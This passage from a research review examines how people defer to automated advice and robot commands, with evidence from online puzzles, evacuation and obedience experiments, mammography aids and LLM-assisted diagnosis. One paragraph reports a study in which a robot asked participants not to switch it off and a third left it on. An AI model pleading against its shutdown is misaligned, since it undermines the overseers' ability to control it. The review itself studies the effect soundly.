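Payment and feedback also made people much better at solving problems alone, raising the success rate from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one problem each participant faced without the AI. They followed a faulty AI less often, but because they could solve more problems without it, it still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 points among people without payment and feedback. That difference could easily be due to chance, since it depends on a single unaided problem per person, but there is no sign that a faulty AI did less damage once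 people had a reason to be careful.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Feedback may account for much of the combined effect, because Fogliato and colleagues found that people agreed less with an algorithm after learning the true outcomes, whereas changing which correct predictions paid more made no detectable difference. People who get feedback after every problem soon learn that the AI is often wrong, but few office workers get similar feedback.

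Payment may also work better on tasks where more effort helps. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online workers in which paying for performance improved quality only on such tasks. Thinking harder can help with a puzzle about the price of a ball, but not with a question about the colour of a team's uniform in a film. This may be why payment and feedback helped people solving puzzles alone so much, while payment did not help people answering the film questions alone in two of the three experiments.

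Shaw and Nave's second study, with 485 people, limited some participants to 30 seconds per problem. These participants solved fewer problems, both with and without the AI. They consulted the AI slightly less often than people with unlimited time (on 49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%). So hurrying people did not make them surrender more. It might have if the AI's answer had already been on the screen, as a fraud score usually is, because asking a chatbot takes time.

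### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus for independent work that they recommend based on their model of effort. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence level. They could accept the answer or go to a second screen to pick a category themselves.

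One group earned 6p for every correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. A third group earned 3p for a correct answer and another 6p if they had solved the problem themselves on a photograph where the AI was not confident.

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
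| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Answered correctly | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

A few pence greatly changed how often people accepted the AI's advice. Those offered the targeted bonus accepted far fewer of the AI's answers when a bonus was available (10.1%) than when it was not (45.2%).

Holstein and colleagues report that the fixed bonus lowered accuracy and the targeted bonus raised it, both by statistically significant amounts. That significance is hard to accept, because each change was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in a group, a difference of that size would ordinarily give a t-value of about 0.5, well within the range of chance. They report values of about 6 and 5, perhaps because of how their test weighted the participants. The fall in acceptance was large enough to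 be significant under any reasonable test.

The targeted bonus looks better on the photographs that people were better at classifying than the AI was, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, as Holstein and colleagues intended. This gain is only a quarter of a standard deviation, so a larger experiment would have to confirm it. The bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the fixed one. An employer who needed as many correct decisions as possible in five minutes would therefore have done best with the fixed bonus, which Holstein and colleagues consider a failure.

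Participants offered the fixed bonus chose "solve" for 87% of the photographs, so they should have taken longer than participants who chose it for half, but they finished more photographs. Many were probably copying the AI's answer, which they had just seen. They could choose "solve", pick the same category on the next screen and collect another 3p if it was right. On photographs where the AI was better than people, the fixed bonus cut acceptance of the AI's answers from 73.4% to 29.7%, but accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy should have fallen if participants had been replacing good advice with their own worse answers.

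Not all of the matching answers were copies, since someone who solves a problem honestly will often reach the same answer as the AI. One participant described taking the bonus when the AI agreed with an answer they were already fairly sure of, which the rules allowed. But whether people copied or agreed, an employer who judged independence by how often staff pressed "accept" would be misled. Under the fixed bonus, acceptance fell by about 37 percentage points, while answers that people recorded as their own but that matched the AI's rose by roughly 30.

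### Paying for accuracy and paying for agreement

People in these experiments responded to the specific thing that researchers rewarded or asked them to justify. They caught more of the aid's mistakes when they were accountable for accuracy, but not when they were accountable for steering. Paying them for correct answers made them overrule a bad AI more often, while paying them for independence mainly made them look independent. Calls for "better incentives" or "more accountability" are therefore of little use unless they specify what people will be rewarded or held accountable for.

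The distinction between rewarding accuracy and rewarding agreement with the software matters most, because the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a clerk handles 100 claims, and the software is right about 90 of them. If she checks every file, she will correct six of the ten mistakes and change nothing else. If she is paid £1 for each correct decision, she earns £90 by following the software and £96 by checking. If she is paid £1 for each decision that agrees with the software, she earns £100 by following it and £94 by checking. Checking therefore raises her pay under the first scheme and lowers it under the second, even though both schemes reward the same decision on 90 of the 100 claims.

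An employer that means to reward accuracy can end up rewarding agreement with the software. Researchers know the right answers because they chose the questions. A council often can't tell which of the people it turned away were honest, so it can't count its clerks' mistakes directly. If a manager instead counts a mismatch with the software's score as an error, she is rewarding clerks for agreeing with the software.

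None of the experiments described here paid people for agreeing with a machine or fined them for overruling it, so they are only indirect evidence about pressure to comply. Holstein and colleagues describe the role of incentives in work with AI as largely unexplored, even for the more ordinary payments they studied.

Indirect evidence suggests that a small financial incentive would be enough to make people agree with a machine. To earn a reward for accuracy, people have to know or find the right answer. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people with 20 cents at stake and feedback on every problem still followed most of the wrong answers they asked for. But a 3p bonus for independence was enough to make most people press a different button, which was all they had to do to earn it. Agreeing with a machine is just as easy. If people respond as readily to a charge for overriding the machine, even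 a small charge could greatly reduce overrides, including correct ones. This prediction should not be treated as a finding.

Researchers could directly test whether pressure changes beliefs by charging some people for overriding the machine and asking everyone privately what they believed. The film questions would suit this well. Researchers could pay 10 cents for each correct answer, charge some participants 10 cents for any answer that differed from the AI's, and pay separately for correct private answers. If the charge also changed private answers, the pressure would have affected what people believed, perhaps because they had stopped thinking about questions on which disagreeing would cost them money.

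Such a test would still involve very small sums. Participants could win or lose at most 60 cents on the film questions, and they could stop at any time. Suppose a clerk earns £26,000 a year and would lose six months' pay if she were dismissed. If she thinks one more override would raise her chance of dismissal by one in a thousand, the override has an expected cost of £13, well over a hundred times what a wrong answer cost in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. She also has to consider what her colleagues and manager will think of her. Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know what effect larger stakes, or stakes involving reputation, would have.

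How long people work under incentives may matter as much as the money at stake. A Tech Policy Press commentary, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets, performance incentives and approval from superiors can make it rational to rely on automation. It adds that people who adapt to such a workplace gradually become worse at noticing errors, especially when questioning the system seems not worth the trouble. An online experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot test this. A clerk who at first accepts scores she knows are wrong, because arguing is too risky, may no longer notice the errors after a year.

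## Experiments on obeying machines that give orders

An order to rename 5,000 computer files cannot be wrong in the way that advice can. A person can obey it without believing anything false about the machine that gave it, so misplaced trust is a poor explanation if people obey reluctantly. Several teams have run experiments with orders like this, mostly using robots that could neither pay nor punish anyone. The best-known experiment is harder to interpret because its robot gave directions that people had some reason to believe.

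### Following a robot in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had 26 people follow a robot to a conference room. The robot took 13 of them straight there and the other 13 by a roundabout route. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that while each participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed the robot.

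Because everyone followed, the experiment cannot show whether the robot's earlier mistake reduced people's trust in it. The sample was also small. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just got lost, all 13 participants would still follow it about one time in 18.

Following the robot was not clearly a mistake either, since it pointed to a real exit and the smoke was in the hallway people had entered through. The follow-up studies were a better test of over-reliance. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants did not leave the way they had come in. That would include anyone who stood in the corridor waiting for a researcher. Some later accounts, such as Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, report that most people followed the robot's suggestion, but Georgia Tech reports only that some did. The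 group sent to the dark room had six people, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that Robinette and colleagues considered several explanations besides trust. Participants may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Most were also students, who may trust technology more than other people do. Georgia Tech adds that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure.

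Wagner's slides report that participants rated the emergency as unrealistic, which gives some support to the first explanation. The slides also report that few people noticed the exit sign. Those who missed it were not disregarding the sign when they followed the robot, though they did know another way out.

People are more sceptical of robots in simulations. Robinette had earlier found that trust fell significantly after a single failure in a navigation task. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which 75% of people followed a robot that offered to lead them to an exit. The share fell to 60% if the robot had already made a mistake, 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and under 12% if both were true.

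*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people trust a faulty robot more, but this is hard to reconcile with the low ratings for realism. Unlike the online participants, people in the building also had a robot in front of them and researchers nearby whose experiment they might spoil.

Designers of rescue robots may want this kind of obedience. Wagner recommends giving the robots police-style lights and forceful gestures, because people often assume that an alarm is false. In the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. But during the 2001 attack, loudspeaker announcements told people to return to their desks, so a more commanding machine could also have caused deaths.

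### Renaming files for a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues gave people the tedious task of changing file extensions from "jpg" to "png", in batches that grew from ten files to thousands. Either a man or a small humanoid robot called Jim supervised them. If participants tried to stop, the supervisor urged them to continue, using prompts modelled on those in Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

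IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes at length from a paper on an experiment in which a man or a robot gave participants orders. Each session ended after 80 minutes or once the participant had objected five times. The researchers had told participants twice that they could quit whenever they liked, but 86% obeyed the man and 46% obeyed the robot.

In the experiment, 46% of participants obeyed the robot, which is a lot given that it was childlike and had no power over anyone. Participants argued with the robot or tried to avoid the task before giving in, which is good evidence that a machine can get people to do things even when they don't trust its judgment. The figures do not support the claim in *Aye, robot* (2014), published on the university's own news page, UM Today, that people obey robots as predictably as they obey humans.

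Some participants assumed the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something unusual, and some treated a person as the real authority. Either response makes a robot easier to refuse than a human experimenter. For example, a participant who decides the robot has broken down can stop without defying anyone.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared obedience to different kinds of robot. Obedience was 46% for a humanoid, 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a machine that looked like a computer server, compared with 86% for a human. The humanoid and human figures are the same as those of Cormier and colleagues, so they probably come from the same sessions and do not replicate the result.

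Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of the robot's body or of whether it seemed to act on its own, and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. An earlier report from the same group had only 32 participants across all three robots, so a gap such as 38% versus 50% could be due to one or two people. Participants in that report protested less when the robot seemed autonomous, and protested most strongly to the server.

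### When people obey humans more

Other experiments have compared human and machine supervisors on different tasks. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński had a professor or a robot tell people to give what seemed to be electric shocks. Haring and colleagues (2021) measured how long civilians, and then military cadets, kept at a tiring task after a human or robot coach urged them on. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had a virtual character or a person on a video call ask people to do 18 embarrassing things, such as dancing like a chicken.

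| Task | Machine in charge | Human in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files for 80 minutes | 46% obeyed | 86% obeyed |
| Giving ten apparent shocks | 90% obeyed | 90% obeyed |
| Tiring task, civilians | Under 10 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
| Tiring task, cadets | 7.8 to 11.4 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| All 18 embarrassing tasks | About 45% obeyed | About 45% obeyed |

The equal rates in the shock experiment are less informative than they look. Ethics rules limited the researchers to ten buttons, the highest labelled 150 volts, whereas Milgram's went up to 450. Science in Poland reports that two people refused in each group, all between the seventh and ninth buttons, so refusals had just begun when the experiment ended. With 20 people in each group, the researchers could also easily have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points.

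In the experiment with embarrassing tasks, the human supervisor was also on a screen and had no advantage over the machine. Human supervisors may therefore be hard to refuse partly because they are in the room. Cadets, who are trained to take orders, kept going longer than civilians for a human coach but not noticeably longer for a robot.

In four experiments with 1,701 people in total, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) found that participants were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind. Participants' age and general tendency to comply also made a difference.

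A company that wanted its staff to do something wrong might therefore do better to have a manager ask them, rather than an AI. But people can refuse an unethical instruction only if they recognise it as one. The council clerk whose software has confused two women sees a high fraud score, which looks like ordinary paperwork. And people who follow an AI less often than they follow a human may still follow it often.

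### Whose authority it is

A machine's authority is borrowed if people obey it because of the person or institution they think is behind it, and its own if they would obey it whoever had put it there.

The robot in Cormier and colleagues' experiment probably drew some of its authority from the researchers and engineers. The researchers told participants they were helping the engineering department test an advanced robot, while a hidden operator in the next room controlled what it said. A participant who kept renaming files could reasonably have thought she was doing the engineers a favour. The psychologists Haslam and Reicher interpret Milgram's results similarly, arguing that his participants actively identified with the goals of the scientists.

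Milgram's variations suggest that an institution's prestige only partly explains obedience. According to the summary in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), 65% of participants gave the maximum shock at Yale, and about 47% did so when Milgram moved the experiment to a run-down office. When the experimenter left the room, obedience fell to about 20%. An insistent presence in the room may matter more than the institution's prestige, and a robot can also stay in the room and repeat orders.

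Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested a robot on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The robot asked passers-by to let it into locked student dormitories at Harvard. The dormitories had signs against letting strangers follow residents through the doors, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week before. Of 16 people who were alone, 3 let the robot in when it was plain. When it carried a box of cookies and had the branding of an invented delivery company on it, 16 of 21 did.

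This result, obtained with a fictional company's brand, is the clearest evidence for borrowing. However, the branded robot also said that it was making a delivery, so people may have responded to that reason rather than to the brand. The robot was also asking a favour rather than giving an order.

Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as an unfounded belief that the robot is neither deceptive nor risky. This definition does not fit some of their participants. Of the 15 individuals and groups who identified the robot as a possible bomb, 13 let it through. They may not have taken the idea seriously, or may have found it awkward to refuse, but they had at least thought of the risk.

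Some people will obey a robot even when nobody visibly backs it. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams placed a robot at the exit of a building to act as a guard. About 60% of people followed its instructions, although nobody had told them it had the authority to give any. They may have assumed that the building's owners had put it there, in which case its authority would again be borrowed from people.

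One way to rule out the possibility that a machine borrows its authority from the people in charge is to have it contradict them. In an experiment with 106 participants, the experimenter told people to switch off a robot at the end of a task, and the robot then asked them not to. A third left it on. Borrowed authority doesn't explain this well, but the robot's own authority may not explain it either. People who felt uncomfortable or tense about the request were more likely to grant it, so they may have felt sorry for the robot.

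### From the laboratory to the workplace

In *Can robots be managers, too?*, Young and Cormier (2014) infer from the file-renaming study that robots may eventually take on some of managers' simpler tasks. The study shows that this is possible, but it is weak evidence of how well employees would obey.

In some ways, the experiments probably understate obedience at work. Participants could walk out and never see the robot again, but a clerk who defies her software has to come back to work the next morning. Researchers also cannot ethically threaten people with anything like losing a job. Wagner thinks that even a robot trying to save lives should not threaten people who refuse to leave. The experiments therefore cannot show how people respond to software that can discipline them. If a machine's authority comes from the organization using it, an employer's software would have much more authority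 than a machine in a university laboratory.

In other ways, the experiments may overstate how readily people obey machines. People who volunteer for a study usually want to help, and most of them have never taken instructions from a robot. They might have learned to ignore Jim after a month of orders. But the robots' small vocabulary may have made them easier to refuse than a current AI model, which can respond to each objection without a hidden operator.

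Giving a machine formal power does not always make people more willing to follow it. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a robot try to change people's answers in attention and memory tasks. The robot was less persuasive when it controlled monetary rewards and penalties than when it acted as a peer. People seem to have resented a robot in charge, and they risked little by resisting it in that experiment. An employee who resents her software just as much may still follow its instructions if she could lose her job for refusing.

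## Studies of doctors who receive wrong automated advice

A doctor who follows a diagnostic program usually has a better reason than someone who renames files for a robot, because the program may have detected something she missed. To measure how often doctors accept wrong advice from such programs, researchers usually give them old cases with known diagnoses and choose which cases come with wrong advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, for example, each participant interpreted 24 chest X-rays, 18 with correct recommendations and six with wrong ones that the researchers had made plausible enough to need checking.

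Some researchers compare doctors who get wrong advice with doctors who get none, which shows whether wrong advice makes doctors perform worse than they would without the aid. Others compare doctors who get wrong advice with doctors who get correct advice. The difference in performance is larger in this second comparison because it includes both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice.

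### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when the software marks the wrong area or nothing at all. Twenty professional mammogram readers saw the software's marks and decided which of 60 women to recall for further tests. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the software missed 20 of the cancers. The readers caught so few that the researchers then showed the same mammograms, without the marks, to 19 other readers.

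| Cases | Correct without the marks | Correct with the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| No cancer, falsely marked | 87% | 92% |
| No cancer, no marks | 88% | 94% |

Detection of the unmarked cancers fell from 46% to 21%. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram, but detection still fell from 54% to 33% when these were excluded.

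The comparison is weaker because Alberdi and colleagues planned it only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers who saw the marks recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even when the software had marked the cancer correctly and should have helped. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. On the bell-curve scale that researchers use to calculate cutoffs, they were about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations more reluctant in four of the rows, and 0.7 for unmarked cancers. A general reluctance of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations would by itself have lowered detection of the unmarked cancers from 46% to about 33%. By this rough calculation, the missing marks explain only about half of the fall.

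A later eye-tracking study avoided the problem by having the same people read with and without AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that ten readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations both ways. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This strongly supports the effect, though the study had very few readers.

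The 20 participants in Alberdi and colleagues' first group had reason to trust the software when it left a case unmarked. All of them had used it in an earlier trial, where only one or two of the unmarked cases in each set of 60 were cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had warned the participants. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

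Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the absence of marks could have misled readers in two ways. Readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something odd and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Its makers did not design it to judge whether an abnormality was cancer. The council clerk could make the same two mistakes, by leaving the file shut or by explaining away the two dates of birth.

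### False marks and wrong suggestions

The evidence that false marks mislead mammogram readers is weaker. Alberdi and colleagues did not set out to study this effect, and their readers recalled slightly fewer healthy women with the false marks visible. In earlier evaluations the software had placed an average of about two marks per case, so readers had probably learned to ignore most of them.

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found, in a random sample of 861 normal cases, that readers were more likely to recall healthy women whose mammograms the software had marked. But the software and the readers may have been reacting to the same suspicious-looking tissue. Showing that the marks caused the recalls would have required comparing readers' decisions on the same mammograms with and without the marks.

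In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. Each experience group gave only 30 ratings with AI and 30 without, so one unusually suggestible reader could account for much of the difference.

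False findings can also harm real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

The best-known experiment on wrong suggestions is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3%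 and 45.5% for the most experienced.

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so the gap between them combines the harm from the wrong suggestions with any benefit from the right ones. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly, the right suggestions would have raised her accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones would have lowered it by 40. The experiment cannot show how much of the gap was harm. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

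The radiologists might have deferred to a human adviser too. Sánchez describes another experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert, and the advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice when unsure.

### Whether expertise protects doctors

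Experts generally seem less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found this across the 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately.

Yet a bad aid can harm good readers more than weaker ones. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the earlier mammography trial, in which 50 readers had each judged 180 cases with and without the software. The original researchers had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues estimated that the software raised detection by 1.6 percentage points when the 44 weaker readers judged the 45 easier cancers, and lowered it by 14.5 points when the six best readers judged the 15 harder ones. That amounts to about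 32 extra detections and 13 lost ones.

The two findings are compatible. An expert may follow wrong advice less often, but when she does follow it, she is more likely to be giving up a correct judgment, because a less skilled reader would often have missed the hard cancers even without the advice.

Some of the decline among the best readers could be due to chance. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the six best readers by their scores without the software, and people chosen for high scores tend to do a little worse the next time. They argue that this did not much affect the results, because readers' overall skill was not significantly correlated with how many cancers they detected without the software. But the p-value was 0.08, so this is only weak support for their argument.

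In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for expertise, concluding that physicians are resilient to wrong AI advice. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, while a separate group of 623 members of the public, given an easier task, did considerably worse when the AI was wrong.

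The physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so even if they had abandoned every correct diagnosis after seeing wrong advice, their accuracy could not have fallen by much more than 11.5 percentage points.

The low accuracy also undermines the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if she was right only on cases where the AI was right. A physician with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would misdiagnose both of two cases where the AI was wrong 78% of the time, without looking at its advice. Medical students were more deferential than physicians by this measure, perhaps because they knew less.

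### Faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

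Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with faulty advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the faulty-advice group. These averages cover all six cases, though the faulty advice contained errors in only three. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the adjusted loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

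Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it. So the loss occurred even though some physicians never saw the advice.

Every participant in the trial had taken the training course, so the trial cannot show that training doesn't work, although it is often described as showing this. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point difference is the benefit the other group got from good advice.

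The size of that benefit is hard to guess, because doctors do not always use good advice well. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 American physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians who had copied its answers would have done much better. Goh and colleagues did not measure why the physicians who had the model scored so far below it, but they suggest that some asked poor questions or dismissed advice that contradicted their first impression.

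Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial were too willing to accept a model's advice, while those studied by Goh and colleagues apparently used it too little. A hospital that responded to the first trial by telling its staff to be sceptical could therefore make the second problem worse.

### Workload and the difficulty of checking

In a 2012 review of clinical and other studies, Goddard and colleagues listed workload, task complexity and lack of time among the conditions that encourage automation bias. This fits the cockpit experiments, in which people missed failures mainly when they had other tasks.

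Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence again and found automation bias in people who had only one task. That task was usually diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the aid's output was hard to check. A pilot can check a reported engine fire by glancing at a few gauges, but a doctor may have to repeat most of the diagnosis to check a program's suggestion. On this view, automation bias depends on total mental effort, whether it comes from a second task or from one difficult task.

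The evidence is too weak to settle whether load affects automation bias, since Lyell and Coiera found that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Load, whether from harder tasks or interruptions, made no difference. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

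People may accept advice they do not much trust if it is hard to check. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The study suggests that they accepted some because the advice seemed plausible, saved effort or was hard to verify. In the model of effort, these participants had a fair idea of the advice's quality, but thinking it through took a lot of effort.

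### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Participants in these experiments could not lose a licence or face a lawsuit for overruling the AI, so pressure to comply explains little of what they did. Doctors at work do worry about these consequences, and insurers that use algorithms to decide what to pay for can add to their worries. Researchers have studied the legal risk by asking members of the public to act as jurors.

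Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Jurors therefore seem to count both following the AI's advice and following normal practice in a doctor's favour.

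In the 2025 study, Michael Bernstein's team measured the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Brown University reports that, in a case about a missed brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case description mentioned no AI. Half did so when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

A radiologist therefore has a reason to comply with the AI's flag even when she is fairly sure that it is false, like the judge who fears blame for overruling a tool. A patient who has an unnecessary scan will probably never sue. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's colleagues, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients experience anxiety and undergo follow-up tests as a result.

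The legal pressure to follow the AI is much weaker when it doesn't flag anything, because a radiologist who sees something suspicious on an unflagged scan can order another test without much legal risk. Fear of lawsuits would therefore make doctors act on too many false alerts, but it doesn't explain well why they missed cancers that the software left unmarked.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong makes them more lenient toward the radiologist. In the case where the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. This is fairer to the radiologist, but it may also give her a little less reason to carefully check a scan in which the AI found no bleed.

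These experiments all measure what jurors think rather than what doctors do. Doctors may not know how jurors would judge them, or may care more about the patient. Sánchez calls the idea that AI leads to more defensive testing an untested hypothesis.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

If doctors search less carefully once they have seen an aid's output, one remedy is to have them judge the case first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people's tendency to accept an answer without thinking. The designs reduced over-reliance on a faulty AI more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

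Asking people to look first may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the films in the normal way before turning to the software's marks. But they did not have to write down a decision at that stage, so they could have settled for a quick first look.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched mammograms either with the computer's cues already showing or on their own before the cues appeared. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. The results gave no sign that knowing help was coming made them search carelessly. They did slightly worse when the cues were correct, missing 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the cues from the start.

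*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar rule on trainee teachers in China, who had to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group of 80 recorded a choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, and another group of 80 saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that chose first. For example, if 40% of answers were correct in the group that saw the recommendation first, about 56% would be correct in the other.

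When the recommendation was good, judging before seeing it lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. This difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop in accuracy. If 80% of the recommendation-first group's answers were correct, the confidence interval for the judge-first group would run from 71% to 82%.

Xu and colleagues randomly varied when physicians saw an AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians who saw it first became noticeably more deferential, particularly when a language model wrote the explanation. The increase for those explanations was 19 percentage points. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so this is a difference of three or four people. The measure also doesn't distinguish deference from not knowing the answer. The order had no detectable effect on physicians'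 final accuracy.

Another option is to show the advice only when it contradicts the person's own answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who received advice this way kept 84% of their correct answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them. They also kept 41% of their wrong answers when the AI correctly contradicted them, and their overall performance did not significantly improve. As with the explanations researchers have tested, a design can make people more likely to stick with their own answers without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

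Doctors may still have legal reasons to make their own judgment before seeing an AI's result. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read a scan twice, and Penn State reports that he first read it before seeing the AI's result. Recording the first judgment would also show whether a doctor who followed the AI had already formed her own opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainee radiologists who changed a grade after seeing an AI's output said that it had shown them something they had overlooked, while others said that they trusted it more than themselves.

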